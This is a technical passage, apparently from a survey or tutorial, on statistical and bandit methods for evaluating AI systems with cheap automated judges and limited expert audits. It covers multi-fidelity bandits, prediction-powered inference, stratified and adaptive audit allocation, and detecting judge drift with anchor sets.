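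If the rewards are correlated across arms, or an opponent chooses them, the regret over T rounds with B queries is at least of order √(T − B). With 100,000 rounds and 1,000 queries, √T is 316 and √(T − B) is 315, so the queries barely help. In the example that proves this, each of two arms is best on half of the rounds, and they differ only in how far they fall behind on the other half. A query reveals which arm is best in the current round, but both are best equally often, so the answers never show which is better on average. The margins are also small, so each query gains little in the round where it is made.

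Two versions of a legal assistant answering the same question will usually have correlated rewards, because a hard question is hard for both. The lower bound describes the worst correlated case, and queries may still help in milder cases. But without knowing more about how the two versions fail, the firm cannot count on the T/B rate.

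## Multi-fidelity bandits, which buy cheap approximations before expensive measurements

Without a proxy, a learner gets no information about a round unless it pays for a verdict. Suppose the firm instead has 100 versions of its legal assistant and two ways to test them. A judge's mark on one answer costs 1 unit, and a lawyer's verdict costs 100. Even a biased judge could rule out most of the versions because they are so poor, and the firm wants to shorten the list with marks and save the lawyer for the few that remain. Learning theorists call this a *multi-fidelity bandit*. *Fidelity* is the accuracy level of a measurement, and in each round the learner chooses both an arm and the fidelity to pay for.

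*The Multi-fidelity Multi-armed Bandit* (Kandasamy, Dasarathy and colleagues, 2016) analyses the problem for any number of fidelities, but two are enough to show the idea. A cheap play returns a proxy score for the chosen arm, and an expensive play returns a verdict. The learner does not compare the two on the same answer, so it has no residuals and cannot compute the corrected estimate. Instead, it is given a *bias bound* ζ (zeta), and every arm's long-run average proxy score lies within ζ of its true quality. Ao and colleagues proved that proxy scores alone cannot identify the best arm if the bias may differ between arms. With a known bias bound, however, proxy scores can show that an arm is not the best.

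The learner has a total budget Λ for both kinds of measurement. Each unit it uses on an arm adds to the regret the gap in true quality between that arm and the best one. For a version that is 0.3 worse than the best, a verdict, which uses 100 units, therefore adds 30, and a mark, which uses one unit, adds 0.3. This definition of regret comes from online advertising, where the budget is display time and a short showing is the approximate measurement. A poor advertisement loses clicks for as long as it runs, even during a test. The definition suits private testing less well, because a bad answer that only the judge sees harms nobody. Kandasamy and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty for robots tested in simulators and leave such cases open.

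### How MF-UCB chooses

The MF-UCB algorithm builds on upper confidence bound (UCB), a standard bandit method. UCB calculates the highest quality each arm could plausibly have, given the results so far, and plays the arm with the highest bound. An arm's bound can be high because the arm is good or because the learner has hardly tested it. More tests lower a poor arm's bound until the learner stops choosing it.

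MF-UCB calculates two such figures for every arm. For scores between 0 and 1, after n₁ proxy scores and n₂ verdicts on the arm, they are

U₁ = average proxy score + √(ρ ln t / 2n₁) + ζ

U₂ = average verdict + √(ρ ln t / 2n₂),

where t counts all plays so far and ρ sets how cautious the learner is. The square root is the sampling margin, which allows for chance and is infinite before the first measurement. U₁ also includes ζ, in case the proxy underrates the arm. On each round the learner

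1. takes the smaller of U₁ and U₂ as the arm's upper bound, since both are valid and the smaller is more informative;
2. chooses the arm with the highest upper bound;
3. buys a proxy score if the sampling margin in U₁ is still at least γ (gamma), and a verdict otherwise.

Suppose the best version has a true quality of 0.80, ζ = 0.1, ρ = 4, and the learner has made 10,000 plays. A version that averages 0.55 over 2,000 marks has an upper bound of 0.55 + 0.096 + 0.1 = 0.746. The best version's upper bound is almost certainly at least 0.80, so the learner doesn't choose the weaker version, even though it has never asked the lawyer about it.

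The threshold γ is needed because marks can never reduce U₁ below the judge's average plus ζ, so further marks add little once the sampling margin is small compared with ζ. Kandasamy and colleagues set γ = ζ√(λ₁/λ₂), where λ₁ is the price of a mark and λ₂ the price of a verdict. The marks an arm receives before its first verdict then cost as much as the verdicts that would reduce the margin to ζ.

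For the legal assistant, γ is 0.01. After a million plays, a version needs about 276,000 marks, which cost as much as 2,760 verdicts, before the learner gets a verdict on it. A practical system would probably switch earlier, and less cautious thresholds worked better in later experiments by the same group.

### Why the bias bound carries the argument

The proof of the regret bound depends on the best arm's upper bound staying above its true quality, so that the algorithm keeps considering that arm. U₁ has this property because the best arm's proxy average is at most ζ below its true quality, and U₁ adds ζ to cover the gap.

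If ζ is too small, the learner can discard the best arm for good. Suppose the judge underrates the best version by 0.15, so that its marks average 0.65, but the firm has set ζ to 0.1. With many marks, U₁ approaches 0.75. A second version has a true quality of 0.77, and enough verdicts bring its upper bound close to 0.77. The learner then returns to the best version only when that version's sampling margin exceeds about 0.02. Because this margin is above the threshold of 0.01, the learner buys another mark each time and never buys the verdict that would reveal the judge's error. It spends nearly all its remaining budget on a version that is 0.03 worse, so regret grows in proportion to spending.

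The damage is limited because the best version's upper bound stays above roughly 0.75. The learner cannot settle on anything worse than that, so it loses at most 0.05 per unit, the amount by which the firm set ζ too low. If the judge overrates a poor version by more than ζ, the mistake costs money but is temporary, because the version stays in contention only until verdicts lower U₂.

Lowering ζ also lowers γ, which postpones the verdicts. With ζ = 0.01 instead of 0.1, a version needs a hundred times as many marks before its first verdict. At ζ = 0, no version would ever get a verdict, and MF-UCB would become an ordinary bandit method that maximises the judge's marks.

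A large ζ is safe but wasteful. At ζ = 0.4, even an accurate judge's marks cannot rule out a version that is 0.4 worse than the best. Real judges may need a fairly large ζ. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the judge's estimate of the gap between two models was off by 0.175, so its bias on at least one of them was 0.0875 or more. The firm must also know ζ before it starts, whereas some methods for choosing between systems assume nothing about the size of the bias.

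### What the cheap level saves

Call an arm a survivor if the proxy cannot rule it out, and let K′ be the number of survivors. In the analysis, these are the arms whose proxy average is at most ζ + 2γ below the best true quality, which is 0.12 for the legal assistant. The regret of MF-UCB is then of order

(λ₁K + λ₂K′) × log(Λ/λ₂),

compared with λ₂K × log(Λ/λ₂) for a learner that buys only verdicts. With 100 versions, prices of 1 and 100, and five survivors, the first factor is 100 + 500 = 600. The learner without a proxy has 10,000, about 17 times as much. Free marks would reduce the 600 only to 500. If 50 versions survived, it would rise to 5,100, and the advantage would shrink to a factor of two.

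These figures leave out the logarithm, which is the same for both learners, and the more important differences in quality between arms. The number of measurements needed to rule out an arm grows with the inverse square of its distance from the best arm. The surviving arms tend to be close to the best, so they need the most verdicts, and the proxy hardly reduces the number they need.

The more detailed bound in the proof shows how much this matters. Suppose 95 versions are 0.4 worse than the best, four are 0.05 worse, and the judge is accurate. Leaving out the common factor ρ ln(Λ/λ₂), the 95 poor versions contribute 47,500 to the bound for a learner that uses only verdicts, and about 840 for MF-UCB. The four close rivals contribute 16,000 for either learner, and the marks that MF-UCB collects on them add 1,000. The totals are 63,500 and about 17,800, so MF-UCB's advantage is a factor of 3.6,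 not 17.

The short formula also omits the constant number of verdicts needed on each arm that the proxy rules out, to cover the rare cases in which a confidence bound fails. For ρ = 4, this averages about 2.5 verdicts per arm, or about 24,000 units for 95 versions, regardless of budget. The theorem requires ρ slightly above 4. It also requires a budget above an unspecified minimum, because the learner starts by using only the proxy.

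Kandasamy and colleagues also prove a lower bound that MF-UCB matches up to constants for many arms. MF-UCB may fall short of the bound on arms that the proxy could exclude only by a small margin. For some of these arms, continuing with proxy plays would use less of the budget than switching to verdicts, but the learner can't identify them without collecting the verdicts that those plays would save.

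In simulations with 200 to 1,000 arms and two to five fidelities, MF-UCB had lower regret than UCB on all four test problems. It played most of the very poor arms only at the lower fidelities. In two of the problems, the best arm looked worse than some inferior arm at the lower fidelities, so relying on the proxy alone would have failed. But the simulations drew every bias from within the range the algorithm assumed, so they do not show what happens when ζ is wrong.

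### Settling on the best arm of the approximation

A simpler plan is to find the arm with the best proxy scores and spend the verdicts on it and its closest competitors. *Multi-fidelity Gaussian Process Bandit Optimisation* (Kandasamy, Dasarathy and colleagues, 2019) shows why this can fail. The arms in the paper are points in a continuous range, such as the possible values of a program setting. A Gaussian process is a probability model in which nearby points tend to have similar values, so measuring one point also gives information about its neighbours.

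Their illustration shows the proxy and the true quality as two curves with peaks in different places. A learner that searches only a narrow region around the proxy's peak misses the true one. A very wide region contains the true peak, but searching it takes so many expensive measurements that the proxy is of little use. If the curves have several peaks, the best point may be far from the proxy's highest peak. Suppose the proxy gives 0.82 at setting 3 and 0.78 at setting 8, while the true values are 0.74 and 0.84. A learner that measures only around setting 3 will not discover that setting 8 is better.

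With ζ = 0.1, a multi-fidelity learner keeps setting 8 as a candidate, because its proxy value plus ζ, 0.78 + 0.1, exceeds every true value. The learner keeps every point whose proxy value is no more than ζ below the best true value, and these points can form several separate regions. In an illustrative run by Kandasamy and colleagues, the learner explored mainly with cheap measurements and then found the true peak with four expensive ones.

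They also tested the simpler plan, in which the learner searched the proxy at length and then made expensive measurements in descending order of proxy value. Its regret often barely fell once the expensive measurements began, and in every such case the learner was stuck near the proxy's peak.

The Gaussian-process experiments also handled an unknown ζ, which the learner initially set to 1% of the range of its first measurements. Whenever an expensive measurement differed from the cheap estimate by more than ζ, the learner repeated the cheap measurement at the same point. If the difference remained, it raised ζ to twice that difference. This method has no guarantee, and it detects errors only at points where the learner takes an expensive measurement. If the cheap estimate underrates a point and the learner never takes an expensive measurement there, the point stays underrated unless errors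 elsewhere raise ζ.

In one test the proxy was the exact negative of the true curve. The learner did worse than methods that ignored the proxy, but eventually reached low regret. A proxy can also be useless if it uses too much of the measurement budget. When a proxy measurement used half as much of the budget as a direct one, the multi-fidelity method did no better than the corresponding method without a proxy.

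### Proxies that improve with use

MF-UCB assumes that the bias bound stays the same, but a developer can often improve a judge by calibrating or further training it. *Beyond Static Bias* (Lu, Hong et al., 2026) studies a proxy that becomes more accurate for an arm each time the learner queries that arm, while the arm's true quality stays fixed.

They replace ζ with a *mismatch certificate*, a known function C(n) for each arm. The absolute biases of the proxy's first n queries sum to at most C(n), so the average of those n scores is off by at most C(n)/n, apart from sampling noise. The algorithm allows for a bias of β(n), the largest value of C(s)/s over all s ≥ n, so the allowance never increases as n grows.

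Suppose the bias on query number s is at most 0.4/√s. The biases on the first n queries then add up to at most 0.8√n, and dividing by n gives an allowance of β(n) = 0.8/√n for the average. After 100 queries, the next score has a bias of at most about 0.04, but the allowance is 0.08 because the average still includes the early scores, which can be more biased.

The algorithm, TACC (Threshold-Based Adaptive Continuation Companion), chooses arms in the same way as MF-UCB, with β(n) in place of ζ. When the sampling margin falls below γ, MF-UCB requests a verdict, but TACC first calculates how far more proxy queries would reduce β. It continues with the proxy if some permitted number of further queries would reduce β by at least 2ηγ, where η is a setting between 0 and 1. Each arm has a cap on these extra queries over the whole run, and together they may cost no more than one verdict.

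In the main experiment with language models, γ was 0.025, η was 0.0001 and the cap was 128, so reducing the allowance by 0.000005 was enough to justify continuing. With the β above, 128 more queries after the first 16,000 would reduce it by 0.000025, so TACC would continue.

The regret guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound includes proxy queries for every inferior arm, but the number of verdicts grows with the logarithm of the budget only for arms that the proxy fails to rule out, either by the usual threshold or during the extra queries. If such an arm is Δ worse than the best, the bound allows about 4ℓ/Δ² verdicts, where ℓ is the logarithmic factor. With ℓ = 10 and Δ = 0.1, that is 4,000 verdicts. If the extra queries rule the arm out, the bound allows one verdict and at most 128 more proxy scores.

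The saving for such an arm can be large, but there may be few such arms. With ℓ = 10, an arm needs about 16,000 cheap queries to reach the threshold of 0.025, so 128 more add less than 1%. The proof also assumes that an arm the proxy has ruled out stays ruled out until the extra queries end. The comparison with the fixed threshold is between upper bounds on regret, not regret itself.

In two simulated problems, with 200 and 500 arms, TACC had lower average regret than UCB and two multi-fidelity methods with fixed bias bounds. The advantage was larger when a verdict cost 50 times as much as a proxy score than when it cost ten times as much.

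The next experiment compared four ways of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A verdict was a comparison with the reference answer and used 500 times as much of the budget as a proxy score. Lu and colleagues set the judge's bias with a formula, with one part that shrank with use and a permanent part of 0.05. With a budget worth 256 verdicts, average regret over 200 runs was 4,023 for TACC, 5,201 for TACC without the extra queries, 5,359 for MF-UCB and 5,083 for UCB. MF-UCB, the fixed-bound method, had higher regret than UCB, so it gained nothing from the proxy here.

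The size of TACC's advantage is uncertain. In a run-by-run comparison, its average lead over the version without extra queries is 561 (95% interval 19 to 1,104), but the averages above differ by 1,178. The two figures should agree if they come from the same 200 runs. The permanent bias was also equal for all four arms, so it cancelled in comparisons between them. The experiment did not test the harder case, in which a permanent bias favours one arm.

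Lu and colleagues then trained a small language model as a judge on between 32 and 8,192 examples, and its accuracy rose from 49% to 76%. The average difference between its score for an arm and the arm's true accuracy fell from 0.176 to 0.045 at 512 examples, then stayed between about 0.03 and 0.04. But the largest difference for any arm was 0.062 at 512 examples and 0.093 at 4,096, so a developer who had extrapolated the early improvement would have set the bias bound too low.

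In a five-armed bandit problem using these judges, TACC clearly beat UCB, but its leads over MF-UCB and over the version without extra queries could be due to chance. A learner that always relied on the improving judge and never requested a verdict beat TACC by 1,990 (95% interval 1,521 to 2,458). The trained judge was good enough in this case that verdicts were not worth requesting, but the learner could not have known that beforehand.

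The certificate is the main obstacle to using the method, because Lu and colleagues assume that C(n) is known and leave estimating it to future work. Their model also assumes that a query improves the proxy only for the arm queried, but retraining a shared judge can change its scores for every arm. If that training uses the lawyer's verdicts as examples, the cost of a cheap query has to include the cost of those verdicts.

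## Measuring a system's quality with an automated judge and few expert labels

Measuring the quality of a firm's one legal assistant is simpler than finding the best arm with a bandit method. The 10,000 answers already exist, the judge has marked all of them, and the lawyer can read 200. The firm wants to estimate the assistant's true quality with the smallest possible error, and it has no regret to minimise.

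*Prediction-powered inference*, the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues, is the corrected estimate applied to such a pool: the judge's average plus the average residual of the audited answers. A later version, known as PPI++, first multiplies every mark by a weight λ:

estimate = λ × (average of F over the pool) + average of (Y − λF) over the audited answers.

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 the firm ignores the judge. For a fixed λ and separate random samples of m marks and B audits, Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, give the variance as

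λ² × Var(F)/m + Var(Y − λF)/B.

With thousands of marks, the first term is negligible. The second is smallest when λ equals the covariance of Y and F divided by the variance of F. It then equals (1 − r²) × Var(Y)/B, where r is the correlation between marks and verdicts. Using the judge therefore reduces the number of audits needed for the same precision by a share r². That is 81% if r is 0.9, 25% if it is 0.5, and only 9% if it is 0.3. In the legal example, r is about 0.68, so the reduction is nearly half. The best weight λ there is 0.79, but using it instead of 1 lowers the standard error only from 0.0254 to 0.0245.

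Tuning matters more when the judge is weak. If marks and verdicts have equal variance, the untuned method beats the verdicts alone only when r is above 0.5. At r = 0.3, the residual has 1.4 times the variance of the verdicts, and the firm would need 40% more audits than with no judge.

Ye and colleagues worked with proxies this weak. Their data come from a survey with 68 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1-mini also answered the questions as a "digital twin" of each respondent, using that person's profile. On 21 questions the model gave every respondent the same answer, and on five its answers were negatively correlated with the human ones. The best weight between 0 and 1 was therefore zero on those 26 questions, where the model saved no human answers. The highest weight on any question was 0.72. Some of the residual was noise that no model could remove, because people did not always repeat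 their own earlier answers. On a scale where 1 means identical, respondents' answers scored 0.817 for agreement with their own earlier answers and 0.757 for agreement with their digital twins' answers.

### The square-root rule

So far the lawyer's 200 answers have been a plain random sample. If the judge is reliable on some kinds of answer and erratic on others, the firm can get a more precise estimate by having the lawyer audit a larger share of the kinds on which the judge is erratic.

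Suppose the pool consists of groups. A group makes up a share W of the pool, its residuals have standard deviation S, an audit in it costs c, and the lawyer reads n of its answers. The variance of the overall estimate is the sum of W²S²/n over the groups. One more audit in a group lowers this sum by about W²S²/n², or W²S²/(cn²) per unit of money. If that figure is higher in one group than in another, the firm can reduce the variance at no extra cost by moving money to the first group. At the best allocation the figure is the same everywhere, which means that

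n is proportional to W × S / √c.

Survey statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman. Other things being equal, the number of audits a group gets is inversely proportional to the square root of the cost per audit, so a group whose audits cost four times as much gets half as many.

For two groups of equal size and equal cost, with residual spreads of 0.1 and 0.4, the rule assigns 40 of 200 audits to the first group and 160 to the second. The variance is 0.25 × (0.01/40 + 0.16/160) = 0.00031, about 26% lower than the 0.25 × (0.01/100 + 0.16/100) = 0.00043 from an even split. An even split would need 272 audits to be as precise.

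The gain depends on how much the spreads differ. With spreads of 0.3 and 0.4, the best split cuts the variance by only 2%. A mistaken split can also raise the variance by more than the best split lowers it. If the firm mixes up the two groups in the first example and audits 160 answers in the easy group and 40 in the hard one, the variance is 2.4 times that of the even split.

### Choosing individual answers by uncertainty

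A group can be as small as a single answer. Each answer's audit probability should then be proportional to the expected size of its residual, given everything known about the answer before the audit. Zrnic and Candès call this method *active statistical inference*. They train a second model on earlier audits to predict the size of the residual, then scale the predictions so that the audit probabilities average B/T.

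This second model can be confidently wrong. The lawyer will rarely read an answer that the model wrongly rated as reliable, but when that happens, the answer's residual gets a very large weight. Zrnic and Candès therefore average the model's suggested rate with the constant rate B/T.

Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, reran the published code on the same post-election survey with other mixtures of the constant rate and the uncertainty model. Using only the constant rate gave slightly narrower confidence intervals. On politeness ratings, wine reviews and simulated data, it gave intervals about as narrow as the half-and-half mixture did, and often narrower.

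They then proved a result about audit rules that learn from past rounds. The audit probability may depend on earlier rounds but not on the current item, and it may never exceed B/T on any round. Under these conditions, a learning algorithm with vanishing average regret drives the probability up to B/T and keeps it there, because a higher audit probability always makes the corrected estimate more precise and B/T is the highest allowed.

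The theorem does not cover rules that depend on the current item, such as the one Zrnic and Candès use. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, cites the theorem as proof that uncertainty-driven sampling is asymptotically no better than a fixed rate, which is more than Sfyraki and Wang proved. The cap on each round also prevents a firm from saving audits for later. Suppose the answers with a residual spread of 0.1 all arrive in the first half of the year and those with 0.4 in the second. Under the capped rule, the firm audits both halves equally, although if it expected the change, it would do 26% better with the 40/160 split.

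The case against uncertainty models therefore rests on the experiments. The rule that ignored the current item gave intervals about as narrow as those from the method of Zrnic and Candès, and both did better than auditing at a constant rate with a fixed predictor. Since the new rule soon settled at the constant rate, its advantage over that baseline probably came from retraining the predictor on the audited items, not from choosing items well. The experiments audited between 15% and 40% of the items, so they provide little evidence about a firm that can audit 2%.

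### Sorting by score first

Besides a constant audit rate, another simple alternative is a stratified mean. The firm sorts the answers into bins by the judge's score and draws a random sample from each bin in proportion to its size. It then averages the lawyer's verdicts within each bin and weights each average by the bin's share of the pool. The judge's scores determine the bins, but only the lawyer's verdicts are averaged.

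In the legal example there are two bins, because the judge gives only two marks. The lawyer would read 160 answers that the judge passed and 40 that it failed. With the same pattern of agreement as before, she accepts 134 of the 160 and 2 of the 40. The estimate is 0.8 × 134/160 + 0.2 × 2/40 = 0.68, and its standard error is about 0.024, the same as with the tuned correction. The standard errors match because both methods use the same information. Once the sample contains the right proportion of passes and fails, using the judge's marks to correct the estimate would not change it.

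Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured how much each way of using automatic scores helps. They took four collections in which every item already had a human label, hid the labels, and let each method reveal a limited number. The main limit was a quarter of the labels. Three collections record which of two chatbot responses people preferred: AlpacaFarm (648 pairs), Chatbot Arena (2,870) and HelpSteer3 (2,017). For these, a Mistral model and a Qwen model served as judges. The fourth, AttributedQA, contains the answers of 19 systems to the same 1,000 questions, with human labels for whether the cited evidence supports each answer and an automatic score called AutoAIS. Liu and colleagues compared the methods by mean squared error, which is the variance plus the squared bias.

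Sorting the items into ten bins by score accounted for most of the gain. Without bins, the plain human average had an error 7% to 62% higher on the preference tasks and almost three times as high for one AttributedQA system. The advantage of binning disappeared when Liu and colleagues shuffled the scores among the items, so the advantage came from the information in the scores.

Correction helped only where the bins had not already used that information. Without bins, it reduced the error by 5% to 38% on the preference tasks. With ten bins and a separate weight fitted in each, it increased the error by 3% to 9%, because estimating so many weights from few labels added noise. Even the best possible weights, calculated from all the human labels, would have removed only 1% to 5% of the error across all four collections.

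### Letting the judge's confidence set the audits

If the firm knows where human verdicts vary, the square-root rule can still improve on sampling bins in proportion to their size. Liu and colleagues first estimated that variation from the judge's probabilities. The judge's score is 0.5 both when it puts all its probability on a tie and when it splits that probability equally between a win and a loss, but only the second case implies that the human label is uncertain.

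This lowered the error for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems. The change in error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the best case, human labels did not vary within the five lowest bins, so moving labels away from them did not add error. In the worst case, the rule cut the top bin's quota from 25 labels to five, although the automatic scores there were overconfident. They were close to 1, but people accepted only 77% of the answers. Making the judge's probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 cases, and making them less extreme reduced it in 20.

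There was less to gain on the preference tasks. The largest reduction was 7.1%, for HelpSteer3 with the Qwen judge, where perfect knowledge of the human labels would have allowed 11.1%. In the legal example, the rule would move 14 of the 40 audits from failed to passed answers and cut the variance by 3%.

A firm can also learn the spreads from a pilot. Liu and colleagues used about a fifth of the budget for one, then divided up the rest based on its residuals. Averaging all the labels together can then bias the estimate. If the pilot in one bin happens to include almost no rejected answers, the bin looks uniform and gets few further labels, so the unrepresentative pilot labels keep a large influence on its average. This bias was as large as 1.8 percentage points for some systems. Some estimators avoid it, but with quotas learned from the pilot, they beat the simple stratified mean for at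 most one of the 19 systems.

With all labels pooled, quotas from the judge's probabilities gave a lower error than quotas from the pilot for every system. Averaging the two sets of quotas worked better than either on AttributedQA, where it beat the judge's quotas for 17 of 19 systems, with a median error 7% lower. On the preference tasks, averaging beat the judge's quotas for only one of the eight combinations of task and judge.

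Active methods gave mixed results in the same comparison. Liu and colleagues tested both a version of Zrnic and Candès's method with a hard cap on labels and RobustASI, a successor designed to tolerate poor uncertainty estimates. RobustASI had a lower error than the same procedure with uniform sampling for 18 of the 19 systems, so selecting items by uncertainty helped. But it beat the ten-bin average for only four systems, and the capped method beat it for seven. RobustASI also controls only the expected number of labels, and it exceeded the label budget in about 48% of runs. Adjusting for the number of labels used did not change these counts.

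Judging by these experiments, adaptive selection often looks useful because researchers compare it with a method that makes little use of the judge's scores. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with five to ten bins and proportional sampling, with fewer bins when labels are very scarce. At 100 labels, their ten-bin design for HelpSteer3 used ten bins for each of four task types, which made 40 strata. Thirty of those had only two labels each, and five bins per type gave a lower error.

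### What a smaller error does not guarantee

Reducing the error in each system's estimate does not always make comparisons between systems more reliable. The judge's quotas reduced the error for most AttributedQA systems, but they were worse than proportional sampling at identifying the best of the 19. With 250 labels per system, proportional sampling identified it in 99.1% of runs and the judge's quotas in 97.2%. With 100 labels, the rates were 89.9% and 85.8%. When systems answer the same questions and the lawyer reads overlapping sets, some of the errors cancel in the difference between two systems, and changing the quotas can reduce this cancellation. Procedures designed to identify the best system therefore allocate audits differently.

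Adaptive quotas also make confidence intervals less reliable. For the averaged quotas that did so well on AttributedQA, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in only 88.1% to 93.5% of runs, depending on the system. Pooling is only part of the cause, because coverage with the learned quotas was still only 85.0% to 93.0% when both the estimator and the estimate of its variance were unbiased. A few very high estimates of the variance offset many that were too low, so the typical interval was too narrow.

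### Learning the spreads while spending the budget

Instead of running a separate pilot, the firm can update its estimates of the spreads after every audit. Ye and colleagues developed a method for this, TRD-UCB, for organisations that measure many quantities at once, such as the average answers to 68 survey questions. The aim is to minimise a weighted sum of the variances of all the estimates. If w is the importance of a question's squared error, A the variance of its tuned residual and c the price of a label, the square-root rule says that the number of labels should be proportional to √(wA/c). (For groups within one pool, w is the square of the group's share W.)

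TRD-UCB starts by buying a few labels for each question, three in the experiments. It then repeats these steps until the budget runs out:

1. For each question, it calculates the best weight λ from the labels so far and the variance of the residuals with that weight.
2. It adds a margin for uncertainty, which gives an upper bound on A.
3. It buys the next label for the question with the highest value of w × (upper bound on A) / (cn²), where n is the number of labels the question already has.

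The last expression is the estimated reduction in variance per unit of money. If two questions have ten labels each and residual variances of 4 and 1, the estimated reduction from one more label is 0.04 for the first and 0.01 for the second. As in other upper-confidence-bound methods, the margin makes the learner optimistic, but here the optimism is about how much it can still learn from a question rather than how good an arm is. Without the margin, a question whose first three residuals happened to be similar could go a long time without another label.

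Regret here is the expected final weighted variance minus the weighted variance under the best allocation, which someone who knew all the residual variances could choose. Ye and colleagues prove that regret is of order (ln B)/B². The weighted variance itself falls like 1/B, so the relative loss from not knowing the residual variances shrinks roughly like (ln B)/B. The theorem assumes that answers have a known range, that every question has some residual variance, that nothing changes over time, and that model predictions are unlimited. It also applies to a wider uncertainty margin than the one Ye and colleagues used in their experiments.

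In simulations with 100 questions and 2,000 labels, TRD-UCB produced a weighted variance 3.4% above the best possible, while labeling every question equally often produced one 36.4% above it. TRD-UCB matched the accuracy of equal labeling with 18% to 23% fewer labels.

The saving on the real survey was much smaller, at most 4.5% of the labels. Ye and colleagues sampled repeatedly from the 651 to 2,058 respondents available for each question. TRD-UCB came within 5.2% of the best allocation with 500 labels and within 1.2% with 4,000, so it learned the spreads well. But equal allocation was already only about 10% above the best. The residual variances ranged from 0.024 to 0.239, but the rule depends on their square roots, so even this tenfold difference leaves little to gain if most questions lie in between. When Ye and colleagues also made importance and label costs unequal, TRD-UCB reduced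 the error by up to 40% compared with equal allocation. A firm whose questions differ mainly in importance or label cost already knows these differences and could use most of them without learning anything.

### When the judge changes

All these methods assume the judge stays the same while the firm collects audits, but a firm that monitors a live system for months cannot rely on this. The judge is often a model on another company's servers, and a new version or a revised scoring instruction can change its marks without notice. If the average mark falls from 0.80 to 0.72, the legal assistant may have become worse, or the judge may have become stricter.

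Fresh audits of current answers can distinguish a stricter judge from worse answers, since the lawyer's verdicts show whether quality has fallen. But with few audits this takes a long time, and a change in the residuals doesn't prove that the judge has changed, because it may be worse at a new kind of question. Li proposes an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of old answers with human verdicts, which the current judge rescores at regular intervals without further work from the lawyer. Because the answers and verdicts stay the same, only a change in the judge can shift the average gap between its scores and the verdicts. If the judge's average score on the anchors has also fallen by 0.08, the judge has become stricter, and if that average hasn't changed, the cause lies in the new answers.

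Li's full design has two automated judges. A cheap model scores every item, and a stronger one scores a random 30% and serves as the standard for the system's quality. One monitor raises a system alarm if quality on any topic appears to have dropped. A second raises a judge alarm if the stronger judge's scores on the anchors have moved away from the human labels in either direction.

Both monitors check for a change after every new score, which would cause too many false alarms with an ordinary significance test. When Li ran such a test repeatedly on a sliding window of anchor scores, it raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. His monitors instead keep a running total that works like a gambler's account. The account starts at 1 and grows or shrinks with the result of a bet, placed on each new score, that the judge has changed. If the judge has not changed, the bets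 are fair, and the chance that the account ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often it is checked. There are ten accounts, one for each direction of change in each of the five scoring criteria, so the chance of any false judge alarm is at most 10%.

A stricter judge can set off both alarms, because its lower marks also make the system look worse. The rule therefore attributes the change to the judge if the judge alarm comes before the system alarm or within a set number of items after it, the *guard window*. It attributes the change to the system only if that window passes without a judge alarm.

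Li tested the design on chatbot answers from HelpSteer2 and on summaries of online posts, in streams of 1,200 items with a change after item 300. The main set-up had 200 anchors, with one re-marked after every five items. When Li replaced the stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, most average scores rose by between 0.02 and 0.07. The monitor detected the change in all 60 runs on the chatbot answers, after a median of 498 items, and in 50 of 60 runs on the summaries. With 50 anchors and one re-marked after every 20 items, it detected the change in only four of 60 runs on each dataset.

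That replacement could not cause a false system alarm, because the system monitor reacts only to falling scores. A stricter scoring instruction for the same model was a harder test, since it lowered most scores on the chatbot answers by 0.04 to 0.15. The rule identified the judge as the cause in 91 of 120 runs with a guard window of 50 items, and in 110 of 120 with a window of 300. On the summaries, where the scores fell further, it did so in all 120 runs with the longer window. In half of these runs the system had also become worse, and Li still counts "judge" as the correct answer there, so a firm that gets this answer still has to check the system once it has a reliable judge again.

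The anchors have to detect a change in the judge before the system monitor reacts to it. One test artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25, with a guard window of 50 items and only 50 anchors re-marked every 20 items. The rule wrongly blamed the system in 98 of 120 runs on the chatbot answers. Real declines in the system were also harder to detect than changes in the judge. In the main set-up, the monitor correctly identified 41 of 60 declines on the chatbot answers and 56 of 60 on the summaries, and blamed the judge for two on each. Running it cost about 64% as much as scoring every item with the stronger judge.

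An anchor set can only reveal changes that affect the kinds of answer it contains. If the legal anchors include no tax questions and a new version of the judge becomes more lenient only on tax, the anchors' scores will stay the same. Anchors also cannot replace new audits after a judge alarm. They show that the old residuals no longer apply, but if the questions have changed since the lawyer labelled the anchors, the gap between the judge's scores and the lawyer's labels does not measure the judge's bias on current answers.

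## Deciding whether to audit after seeing the cheap signal

A firm that runs several versions of its legal assistant must choose which one answers each new question, and it can use the lawyer's verdicts to improve its choices over time. Its advisers are rules such as "send tax questions to version 2". The judge marks each answer within seconds. The firm can no longer switch versions at that point, but it can use the mark to decide whether to send the answer to the lawyer or save the audit.

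Lee and Kosorok study the case where the learner sees the proxy before deciding whether to audit. Their algorithm, the Audited Surrogate Bandit (ASB), learns which advisers to trust with a fixed budget of B verdicts over T rounds. "Surrogate" is their word for the proxy.

### One round, step by step

Every adviser has a weight, and all weights start equal. On each round ASB

1. receives the question and adds up the weights of the advisers that recommend each version;
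2. picks a version at random, in proportion to these totals, with a little extra probability for recommended versions that have low totals;
3. works out how much a verdict on this version's answer would help to compare the advisers, which is its *decision relevance*, and sets a provisional audit probability in proportion to it;
4. receives the proxy, predicts the verdict from it, and estimates how large the error of that prediction is likely to be;
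5. raises or lowers the audit probability to match the likely error, and tosses the coin;
6. obtains the verdict if the coin comes up "audit", computes the corrected estimate, and updates the weights.

A fitted model predicts a verdict between 0 and 1 from the raw proxy, the question and the chosen version, so the raw proxy can be on any scale. The corrected estimate uses this prediction as F.

Let s be the share of the total weight held by advisers that recommended the chosen version, and let p be the probability with which ASB chose it. Each adviser gets a coefficient c, equal to (1 − s)/p if it recommended that version and −s/p if it did not. The round's decision relevance is the largest absolute value of c across advisers.

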